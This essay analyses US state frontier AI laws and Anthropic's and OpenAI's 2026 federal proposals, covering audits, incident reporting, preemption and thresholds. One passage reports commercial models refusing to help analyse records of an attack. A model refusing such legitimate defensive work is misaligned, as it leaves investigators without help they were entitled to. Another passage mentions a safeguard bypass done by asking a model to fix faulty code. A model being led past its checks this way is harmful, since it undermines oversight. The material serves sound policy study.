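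Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform state laws.

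Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year. New York governors often sign bills on such terms, so the signed text may never take effect. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the result closely tracks California's law. The amendments replaced the test based on computing costs with a $500 million revenue test, cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

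The bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, saved a few provisions. Industry pushed hard for California's 15-day limit on reporting incidents, the New York Law Journal (2025) reports, but New York kept its 72-hour limit. The state also gave the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, an office to oversee developers and the power to write detailed rules for them, so officials can add to the law's requirements without returning to the legislature. California has no such regulator. However, industry secured softer language on what the New York department may enforce.

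### The Illinois audit

Illinois took the shared text and added an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares it with the other two laws. All three use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and they differ mainly on these points:

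| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits due from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident without imminent danger | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
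| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, along with any other material it reasonably needs. It then reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

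This is a procedural audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company wrote the required documents and followed them. The auditor does not have to judge whether the company's models are safe. A company that commits to one weak test in its framework and runs it properly can get a clean audit. In 2024, Anthropic worried that SB 1047's auditors might have to decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", and the Illinois version avoids that problem.

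Developers also have some control over the conditions of the audit. For security reasons, they may forbid auditors to take notes or remove copies, and they may also redact the report they send to the state. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accounting firms often lack AI safety knowledge and safety researchers often lack formal audit experience.

An auditor with access to internal records can still find out things that outsiders currently cannot, such as whether a developer ran the tests its framework describes or gave its safety staff the authority it claims they have.

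### Anthropic: from if-then safeguards to disclosure

Anthropic set out its general position in October 2024, a month after the SB 1047 veto, in *The case for targeted regulation*, which treats the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a prototype for law. Under the framework's "if-then" structure, a company whose model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability must apply a matching level of security and safeguards. A model that could give real help with a biological weapon would need strong protections before release, while the developer of a weaker model could proceed after quick tests. Anthropic calls this proportionate because the burden grows with measured danger.

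In the essay, Anthropic argues that the law should address the properties of the underlying model rather than its uses, because consumers can use a product such as Claude or ChatGPT to write code, summarise a document or attempt something catastrophic. Anthropic adds that training a frontier model is easier to track than thousands of uses because it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. It concedes that distinctions by use may make more sense for some business products. This position put Anthropic at odds with Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which had argued in Brussels for rules on uses, and with Newsom, who had just faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people deploy a system.

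According to the essay, good regulation needs published safety frameworks, incentives to make them effective, and simplicity. Incentives matter because companies could otherwise "simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Anthropic suggested that regulators might name the dangers a framework must address under some standard of reasonableness, or specify the standards it must meet.

By July 2025 Anthropic was asking for much less. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that large developers publish a framework and a system card, certify that they follow the framework, and face penalties for lying about their compliance. The framework would have to cover weapons risks and harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, but nobody outside the developer would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic argues that rigid government standards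 would soon be obsolete because methods for testing models go out of date within months. This is a fair objection to writing particular tests into a statute, but it doesn't address Anthropic's own concern in the essay about weak frameworks, since a general requirement that safeguards be reasonable would not go out of date with the tests.

Anthropic suggested covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The spending test would cover companies that face lighter requirements under California's SB 53. For example, a new laboratory that raised $5 billion and trained a frontier model before selling anything would need a published framework under Anthropic's proposal. Under SB 53, it would not count as a large developer until its revenue passed $500 million, however capable its model was.

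Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred federal rules but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would formalise what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, and would keep competition from pushing them to disclose less. It also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and power for regulators to update the rules.

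### OpenAI: from preemption to "reverse federalism"

OpenAI initially favored federal preemption of state AI laws. In a March 2025 submission on the government's planned AI strategy, it asked the White House to give developers relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

That August, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane wrote to Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules once it signs the EU code of practice or "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already done both. Lehane argued that federal experts could run tests that a state could not, particularly those requiring classified information, and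 that duplicate rules would help Chinese competitors.

His point about expertise is good, because few state emergency offices could evaluate whether a model helps design a pathogen. But SB 53 did not require officials to run such tests. The request was also generous to the companies, since it tied compliance to signing an agreement and did not specify what would happen if a signatory then ignored it. Unlike a statute, a voluntary agreement allows a developer to withdraw.

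SB 53 includes a narrower form of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet set conditions as an alternative, but it may not designate the EU code. Illinois has a similar provision with a stricter test, which requires the federal rule to be at least substantially equivalent and to require outside audits. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule has broken Illinois law.

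OpenAI supported SB 53 only once it was "pretty clear it was going to pass", according to Gizmodo. In Illinois, the company first backed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Fortune (2026) cites experts who thought the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

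In May 2026, about a month after that dispute became public, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audit provisions. The law expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so victims who could sue a developer before can still do so.

Lehane calls the strategy behind this endorsement "reverse federalism". Large states pass matching laws, which become a national standard in practice, and Congress can later adopt it. "I don't think this was a question of whether regulations were going to happen," he told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. "It was what kind." He modelled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy campaigners widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, especially because they prevented people from suing.

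In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed what states should copy from one another: published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He also warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that make state laws diverge, and said states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI would therefore support a legislature that copied Illinois, but not one that wanted officials to inspect models before release.

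Two months later, Lehane announced support for four more California bills, which the legislature had already passed. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to a recent jump in what its models could do.

- SB 813 sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks. Newsom signed it in September. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.
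- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 813, according to CIO Dive.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make genetic material to order to verify their customers and screen what they ship. Newsom signed it on 30 September, as the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) records.
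- SB 1119 requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. Its outcome is less clear. Newsom signed thirteen bills on protecting children from technology on 10 September, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, and SB 1119 may have been among them.

OpenAI endorsed these bills, but only SB 1119 would place substantial duties on its own product. SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers, AB 1405 regulates auditors, and AB 1864 regulates gene-synthesis firms. However, SB 813 and AB 1405 could ease the shortage of auditors that Illinois faces, and without qualified auditors the Illinois requirement would have little effect.

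Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, is one of the sharpest critics of OpenAI's lobbying. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. He told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills and had weakened New York's law by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. He had expected the company to ask Illinois for the same text without audits, and was pleasantly surprised that it supported them. He said OpenAI's earlier conduct had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", but its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset, perhaps because the company had realised that what it was doing before was not working.

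The timing supports Calvin's reading over the one in Lehane's September announcement. OpenAI endorsed audits in May, before the summer's security incidents and months before it cited the latest jump in capabilities. By May, preemption had failed several times in Congress and OpenAI's liability bill was struggling in Illinois, so the company was running out of other options. New evidence of danger may have moved it further in September.

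### Washington's attempts to stop the states

The House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed this moratorium because Congress had no national rules ready to replace the state ones. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

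Google and Meta were less visible than Anthropic and OpenAI in debates over particular state laws. Both belong to CCIA, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047. CCIA, the industry association TechNet, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (meetrajeshwar, 2025) names Meta alongside OpenAI among the companies in the lobbying battle over the bill. After Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesman called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. The remark doesn't contradict the lobbying for a moratorium, since a company can accept one modest state law and still want Congress to prevent more.

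Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 to pass it, this time as part of the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The aim, as quoted by Mondaq, was to avoid "50 discordant State ones". A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier AI that SB 53 could conflict with. But the order did threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Bores said that New York had defeated an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop it.

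In 2026 the debate in Congress moved towards writing federal rules. Lehane's July article welcomed drafts from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, without endorsing every provision. By early December none of the proposals on frontier AI had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals, including a revised version of Trahan's, and reported that none would override stronger state laws. States could therefore still set stricter rules under these bills, so companies that want a single rulebook would not get one.

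### Fifty rulebooks or three

Developers and the White House argue that a company cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. Lehane adds that a patchwork of state laws is hard for regulators to enforce, confuses consumers, and diverts money from safety, especially at start-ups.

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have so far passed frontier safety laws, and the laws are much alike. Levi and colleagues call them part of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds them so closely harmonised that they effectively set a national standard. The details favour the second reading, because a developer can obey all three laws at once. It can meet every state's deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can use one safety framework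 in all three states, and the audit that Illinois requires breaks no rule in New York. Latham & Watkins advise clients that compliance programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit.

Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of the duties, and those that train only small models are exempt from all of them, so the concern for start-ups is also misplaced here.

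The patchwork argument is stronger for other AI laws than for frontier rules. Politico reports that state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in about a year and that dozens became law, on subjects well beyond catastrophic risk. A small firm that sells hiring software could face different definitions, notices and assessments in each state where it has customers. Preemption would help that firm far more than it would help OpenAI. But a moratorium on all state AI laws would have removed the frontier rules too, although they add little to the patchwork.

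Agreement among three states' laws also does not guarantee that other states will adopt similar ones. New York's financial regulator can write its own rules, and on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop further AI safety measures. California and Illinois accept the case for uniformity within their own borders, since both bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

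State politicians defend their laws by arguing that nobody else is regulating frontier developers. Pritzker said before signing SB 315 that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reports. McNerney said much the same about SB 813. This is a good argument against removing state laws before a federal one exists, because frontier developers would then have no binding rules at all. It is a weaker argument for keeping state laws once Congress has passed one that is as strict.

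The states are not yet doing much to oversee frontier developers either. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits cannot begin until 2028. Nobody can yet judge whether state officials will read developers' frameworks closely or sue a developer that ignores its own.

### Why the laws are mild

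Developers may have accepted these laws because the laws mostly require what developers were already doing. Anthropic says this about SB 53, and the law's text supports it. The largest developers had published frameworks and system cards before any state required them, and SB 53 lets a system card serve as the legally required report.

Critics suspect instead that the laws are mild because the companies had to find them acceptable. After the Illinois endorsement, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* concluded that "these companies are now dictating their own rules". The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 gives this suspicion some support by listing changes legislators made to answer opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised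 the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, made assessments of internal use confidential, and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered.

Nearly all of those provisions would have required more than developers did voluntarily, while the provisions that matched existing practice survived. Most of SB 53 therefore reflects what developers already did, and much of what it omits was left out because of opposition. New York's law followed the same course. Its June version included large fines and a release ban that no developer had volunteered for, and the final version includes neither.

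It is harder to say how much of this the frontier developers achieved. Trade associations and business groups also opposed SB 53, and the committee doesn't identify who asked for each concession. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had particular success through Newsom and Hochul, who were sensitive to how strict laws would affect their states' economies. But a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his influence, and Newsom's spokeswoman said any suggestion that one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions was false. Whatever OpenAI wanted, Wiener had to write a bill Newsom would sign, and Newsom had already vetoed a stricter one and then appointed experts who recommended transparency.

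Illinois doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because its audits went beyond existing law and OpenAI accepted them anyway. California had dropped audits in September 2025 to placate opponents, but OpenAI publicly supported them in Illinois eight months later, which casts some doubt on how necessary California's concessions were.

The laws also do less to preserve existing practice than Anthropic hoped. The company argued in July 2025 that a statute would keep developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. California now requires large developers to keep a framework and publish their test results. But a developer may change its framework at any time, even to remove a safeguard, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI complains that the three leading developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments, but such retreats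 would generally remain legal in all three states if the company announced them and gave its reasons.

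## Anthropic's and OpenAI's federal proposals of June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law on frontier AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies had supported state laws that mostly require developers to disclose what they do, and both now also wanted outsiders to test the most capable models. If a model's test results were bad, Anthropic wanted the government to have some way to block or deter its release, while OpenAI wanted government scientists to give advice and the developer to decide.

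In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) notes that the White House issued an executive order on voluntary testing at almost the same time as the blueprint. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act that week.

The table compares the two plans. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

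| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; AI that speeds up its own development |
| Developer's own tests | Covers all four risks, with public results and a public risk report every six months | Covers all listed risks, with public transparency reports |
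| Outside checks | An independent evaluator publishes its own view of the risks | CAISI evaluation before release, a yearly compliance audit, and periodic technical assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | No deadline given; deployed models only |
| Power over releases | An agency can seek fines, bans or restrictions for four listed violations | None; CAISI only recommends |
| Missing evaluation | Counts as a violation | Developer may release if CAISI missed its deadline |
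| State laws | Preempted only by an equally strong federal law, and only on the matters it covers | Preempted on the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place |

Both lists of risks leave out the harms behind most other AI laws, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Khan calls OpenAI's narrow definition of safety defensible because it covers the catastrophes, but also convenient because it omits the harms that create everyday compliance costs for a company selling products. Both points also apply to Anthropic's list, which is narrower still. It omits chemical weapons, so a developer would have no duty to test whether its model helps someone make a nerve agent. In *AI #173*, the blogger Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic chose its four risks well but wants a general category for unforeseen dangers.

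### Why Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends Anthropic's earlier preference for transparency laws as right for its time. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people build biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the main dangers.

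He draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. When a company sets itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he says, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore wanted developers to publish their tests and incidents first, so that lawmakers could later use the evidence to write precise rules.

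By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as his essay, says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected biological risks might come next, followed by risks from AI systems acting on their own. Because Congress can take several years to pass a law, he wanted it to start before those risks appeared.

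Disclosure laws rely on someone acting on what a developer discloses. Under the state laws, a developer could publish an alarming test result and still release the model, provided its own safety framework allowed this. Customers might object, but the result could also attract criminals who want the dangerous ability. The evidence for going beyond disclosure is uneven. Mythos shows that the cyber risk is real, but Amodei writes only that the other risks "may" follow.

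### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. He says the most powerful systems may later look more like nuclear material and need stricter rules.

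The framework that Anthropic published with the essay is milder than this comparison suggests. The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, whereas Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model without certification and let the government intervene only after finding a violation. Mowshowitz calls the proposal a "prior restraint licensing regime", which fits the essay better than the framework.

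In some respects the framework is closer to bank supervision, the comparison Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. The developer would report on all its public models every six months, but would publish a system card only for a release that is materially more capable than its earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards.

### Who could stop a release

Anthropic presents its blocking power as one possible approach, and says lawmakers could start with something lighter. A government agency would read the developers' reports and the outside evaluations. It could act only if it found one of four violations:

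1. The developer had not completed or published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

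Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, with a fast procedure or a temporary order available if a catastrophe were imminent. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and it would have to treat all developers alike. Amodei says he fears political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

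Suppose an evaluation finds that a new model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend better safeguards, but the developer could publish that advice with its reasons for disagreeing and release the model the same day. If people died, victims might be able to sue. Under Anthropic's plan, the finding would itself be a violation, and the agency could ask a court to stop the release.

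If the outside evaluator were satisfied but the government's own scientists were alarmed, Anthropic's agency could not act on the scientists' judgement. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. Under OpenAI's plan, the government scientists would be the evaluators, so their warning would at least become public. Anthropic's agency would therefore have more power than CAISI but would depend on other people's findings to use it.

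### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI had called for licensing in 2023, but it now gave several reasons for leaving the decision to developers. It said developers learn from each version when they release models gradually, and it didn't want evaluations to discourage this. It preferred many sources of expertise to a "single institutional gatekeeper". It also said that CAISI was still building its capacity and should take on new duties only as it gained the means to perform them.

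Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal for entity-based regulation, called OpenAI's plan reasonable in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thought that having a civilian agency run mostly unclassified tests was the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system. He worried that the White House order, which made the process classified, could lead to licensing.

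The blueprint is less consistent on who should decide. OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI should come from democratic processes and not be left to any one company. Yet under the blueprint, each company would decide alone whether to release a model that CAISI had warned about. OpenAI could answer that CAISI's findings would inform Congress, which could then change the law, but changing the law would take much longer than releasing a model.

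Khan argues that OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. She accepts that the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, and thinks disclosure and liability could be enough for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo. She also objects to the deadline rule, under which an overworked CAISI would let models through by default, and would prefer a limited extension. The extension would delay developers somewhat, but it would also remove any advantage they might gain from an underfunded CAISI.

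Mowshowitz worries less about the missing power. He expects that if a test result were alarming enough, national security officials would act whatever the law said and the large developers would cooperate. He finds the blueprint "highly reasonable" overall but doubts that its promise of "meaningful accountability" will survive. He argues that fines of a million dollars are far too small for companies of this size, and that even a billion might not be enough without some power to force compliance. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Anthropic's proposal gives amounts, but Anthropic's would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue.

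### The government stops a model anyway

Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the White House imposed export controls that took two of the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. According to Mowshowitz, officials gave about 90 minutes' notice on a Friday afternoon. They said someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that the method was to ask the model to fix faulty code, and that older models could find the same weaknesses.

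The White House had already pressured Anthropic informally. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked the company not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently out of concern about the model's cyber abilities.

These episodes suggest that the government could still stop a release under a law that gave it no blocking power. It stopped Fable without publishing an evaluation, listing violations or going to a judge. Anthropic's proposed safeguards would have made such a decision much harder under its own framework, but they would not necessarily stop officials from using export controls instead. Mowshowitz also doubts that an exception for "imminent" danger would restrain a government that had just treated Fable as an imminent danger without, in his view, good reason.

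### Evaluators and incident reports

Anthropic's proposal would give outside evaluators a broader role than that of the auditors Illinois requires, who check only procedures. The evaluators would examine the models themselves, read the unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. Anthropic was wary of broad judgements by auditors under SB 1047, but it now wants outsiders to judge how dangerous its models are.

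To keep developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators so that they don't depend on the company they are examining. Anthropic presents these measures as options, but it would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's passage, even though it concedes that no mature evaluation industry exists.

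OpenAI's plan has the same shortage, because it needs private auditors and CAISI-certified assessors as well as CAISI's own staff. Khan questions why so much of the work should go to private firms when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, which would be quicker to arrange and would remove the conflict of interest of a company paying its assessor. Anthropic accepts that a government evaluator might eventually replace private ones.

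Anthropic already submits its systems to CAISI and to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and OpenAI has a voluntary agreement with both. A law requiring CAISI evaluation would stop both companies from withdrawing and would extend evaluation to developers that have never volunteered.

Anthropic's proposal for incident reporting goes beyond California's rules in one respect, by requiring developers to report any theft of a covered model's trained parameters, even if nobody is hurt. Its 15-day limit matches California's but is much longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. OpenAI would also cover dangerous behaviour by a model, but only for deployed models. Neither definition clearly covers that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were still being tested and Anthropic's wording for loss of control requires death or injury.

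Khan expects years of argument over what counts as an incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents it covers. She also notes that a reporting duty would miss many incidents with open-weight models, because developers can't monitor those models.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer might reserve a powerful model for its own engineers and use it to design the next one. OpenAI calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it may become the most important frontier safety issue of the decade. Anthropic addresses much the same concern under the heading of automated research and development, which it fears could make the other three risks arrive faster.

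Under Anthropic's plan, the six-monthly risk report would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than those the public can use. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models. Mowshowitz is therefore wrong to say that the proposals "entirely ignore" internal development and deployment, but he has a point about enforcement. The agency's remedies concern deployment, and the plan doesn't clearly let it halt a training run. A court might read "deployment" to include internal use, since Anthropic uses the word that way elsewhere in the plan.

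OpenAI's proposed CAISI evaluation would take place before public release, so a model that is never released would not trigger it. OpenAI also proposes periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, which would partly fill this gap. Their first priorities would be progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful internal models, security and internal monitoring. The findings would go to CAISI, whereas the risk reports in Anthropic's proposal would be public apart from redactions.

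OpenAI's assessments would go further than Anthropic's reports, but the company admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. It wants CAISI to develop one with developers, academics and security agencies. Khan warns that whoever defines that measurement also defines what counts as dangerous, so developers could shape the rules even under a neutral law. She accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

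### Three developers and three thresholds

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem small but have often obstructed legislation. Anthropic's scope test shows how much they matter. A developer must meet both conditions:

- it develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP of training
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

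The compute threshold of 10^25 matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. Because the test also requires large revenue or a large research budget, Mowshowitz considers money the real threshold and compute a secondary check. He worries that people will see the compute figure and overlook the financial condition.

The first of three hypothetical companies is an established software company that earns $4 billion a year from AI and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is a start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but earns only $30 million and spends $700 million a year on research. The third is a security company that earns $2 billion from AI. It used the outputs of another firm's open-weight model to train a smaller model, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that is very good at breaking into computer networks. None of the three has trained a larger model than the one described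 here.

| | EU rules for systemic risk | California SB 53 | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered, with light duties | Not covered |
| Security company, 8 × 10^24 | Not covered unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up trained by far the largest model, but Anthropic's proposed rules would not cover it until its research spending or revenue grew. The EU would apply its systemic-risk rules regardless of the company's revenue.

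None of the three thresholds covers the model that is best at hacking. If the security company had also trained the large model from which it distilled the small one, it would be a covered developer under Anthropic's plan, and its risk report would have to discuss every model it offers to the public. But the duty to publish a system card and the power to block apply to "covered" models, and the small model would probably not be one.

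Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less computation in future and that a capability threshold may then make sense. If lawmakers replaced the 10^25 FLOP condition with a test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network or give substantial help with a biological weapon, the security company would be covered. The established company would no longer be covered if its larger model could do neither. The start-up would remain exempt, whatever its model could do, unless lawmakers also changed the financial condition.

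The security company would then have a reason not to test for the ability, which is Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to capability thresholds. Lawmakers could require a short screening test for models well below 10^25 FLOP and apply the full duties only to models that fail it, but this would put a small burden on many more developers.

OpenAI gives no figures, so the exercise can't be repeated for its proposal. The pre-release evaluations would cover "the most capable" models, and the periodic assessments would apply above capability thresholds that someone else would have to set.

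### Whether the costs protect the largest companies

Critics suspect that developers recommend expensive rules because they can afford them. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to join the frontier. A centre at Fudan University argues that Amodei's emphasis on risk also builds Anthropic's credibility and strengthens its market position ahead of a possible flotation. It adds that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the claims are false.

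OpenAI replies in its blueprint that rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law" and should cover only the most serious risks. As Khan points out, this is only a promise until someone sets the threshold and decides who pays. The financial condition in Anthropic's proposal is more concrete, since it would exempt the hypothetical start-up from compliance costs. The burden would still fall unevenly on the companies covered. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent.

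Raising the financial thresholds would protect more small competitors but leave a larger number of powerful models untested. Public funding for evaluations, which both companies support in some form, would lower the cost of testing without exempting those models.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes a different harm, caused by safeguards themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, commercial frontier models refused to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, and investigators used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to finish the work in hours. Rules that favour tightly controlled models could leave defenders dependent on a few companies' decisions about access.

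### When federal law should replace state law

In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) repeated that once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, Congress should preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and the environment. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour, and compliance with federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

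A law based on OpenAI's blueprint would probably not meet Anthropic's condition, because it would give the government no power to block a release. But the condition is weaker than it appears on incident reports, because a federal law with Anthropic's 15-day limit would meet it and could displace the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois.

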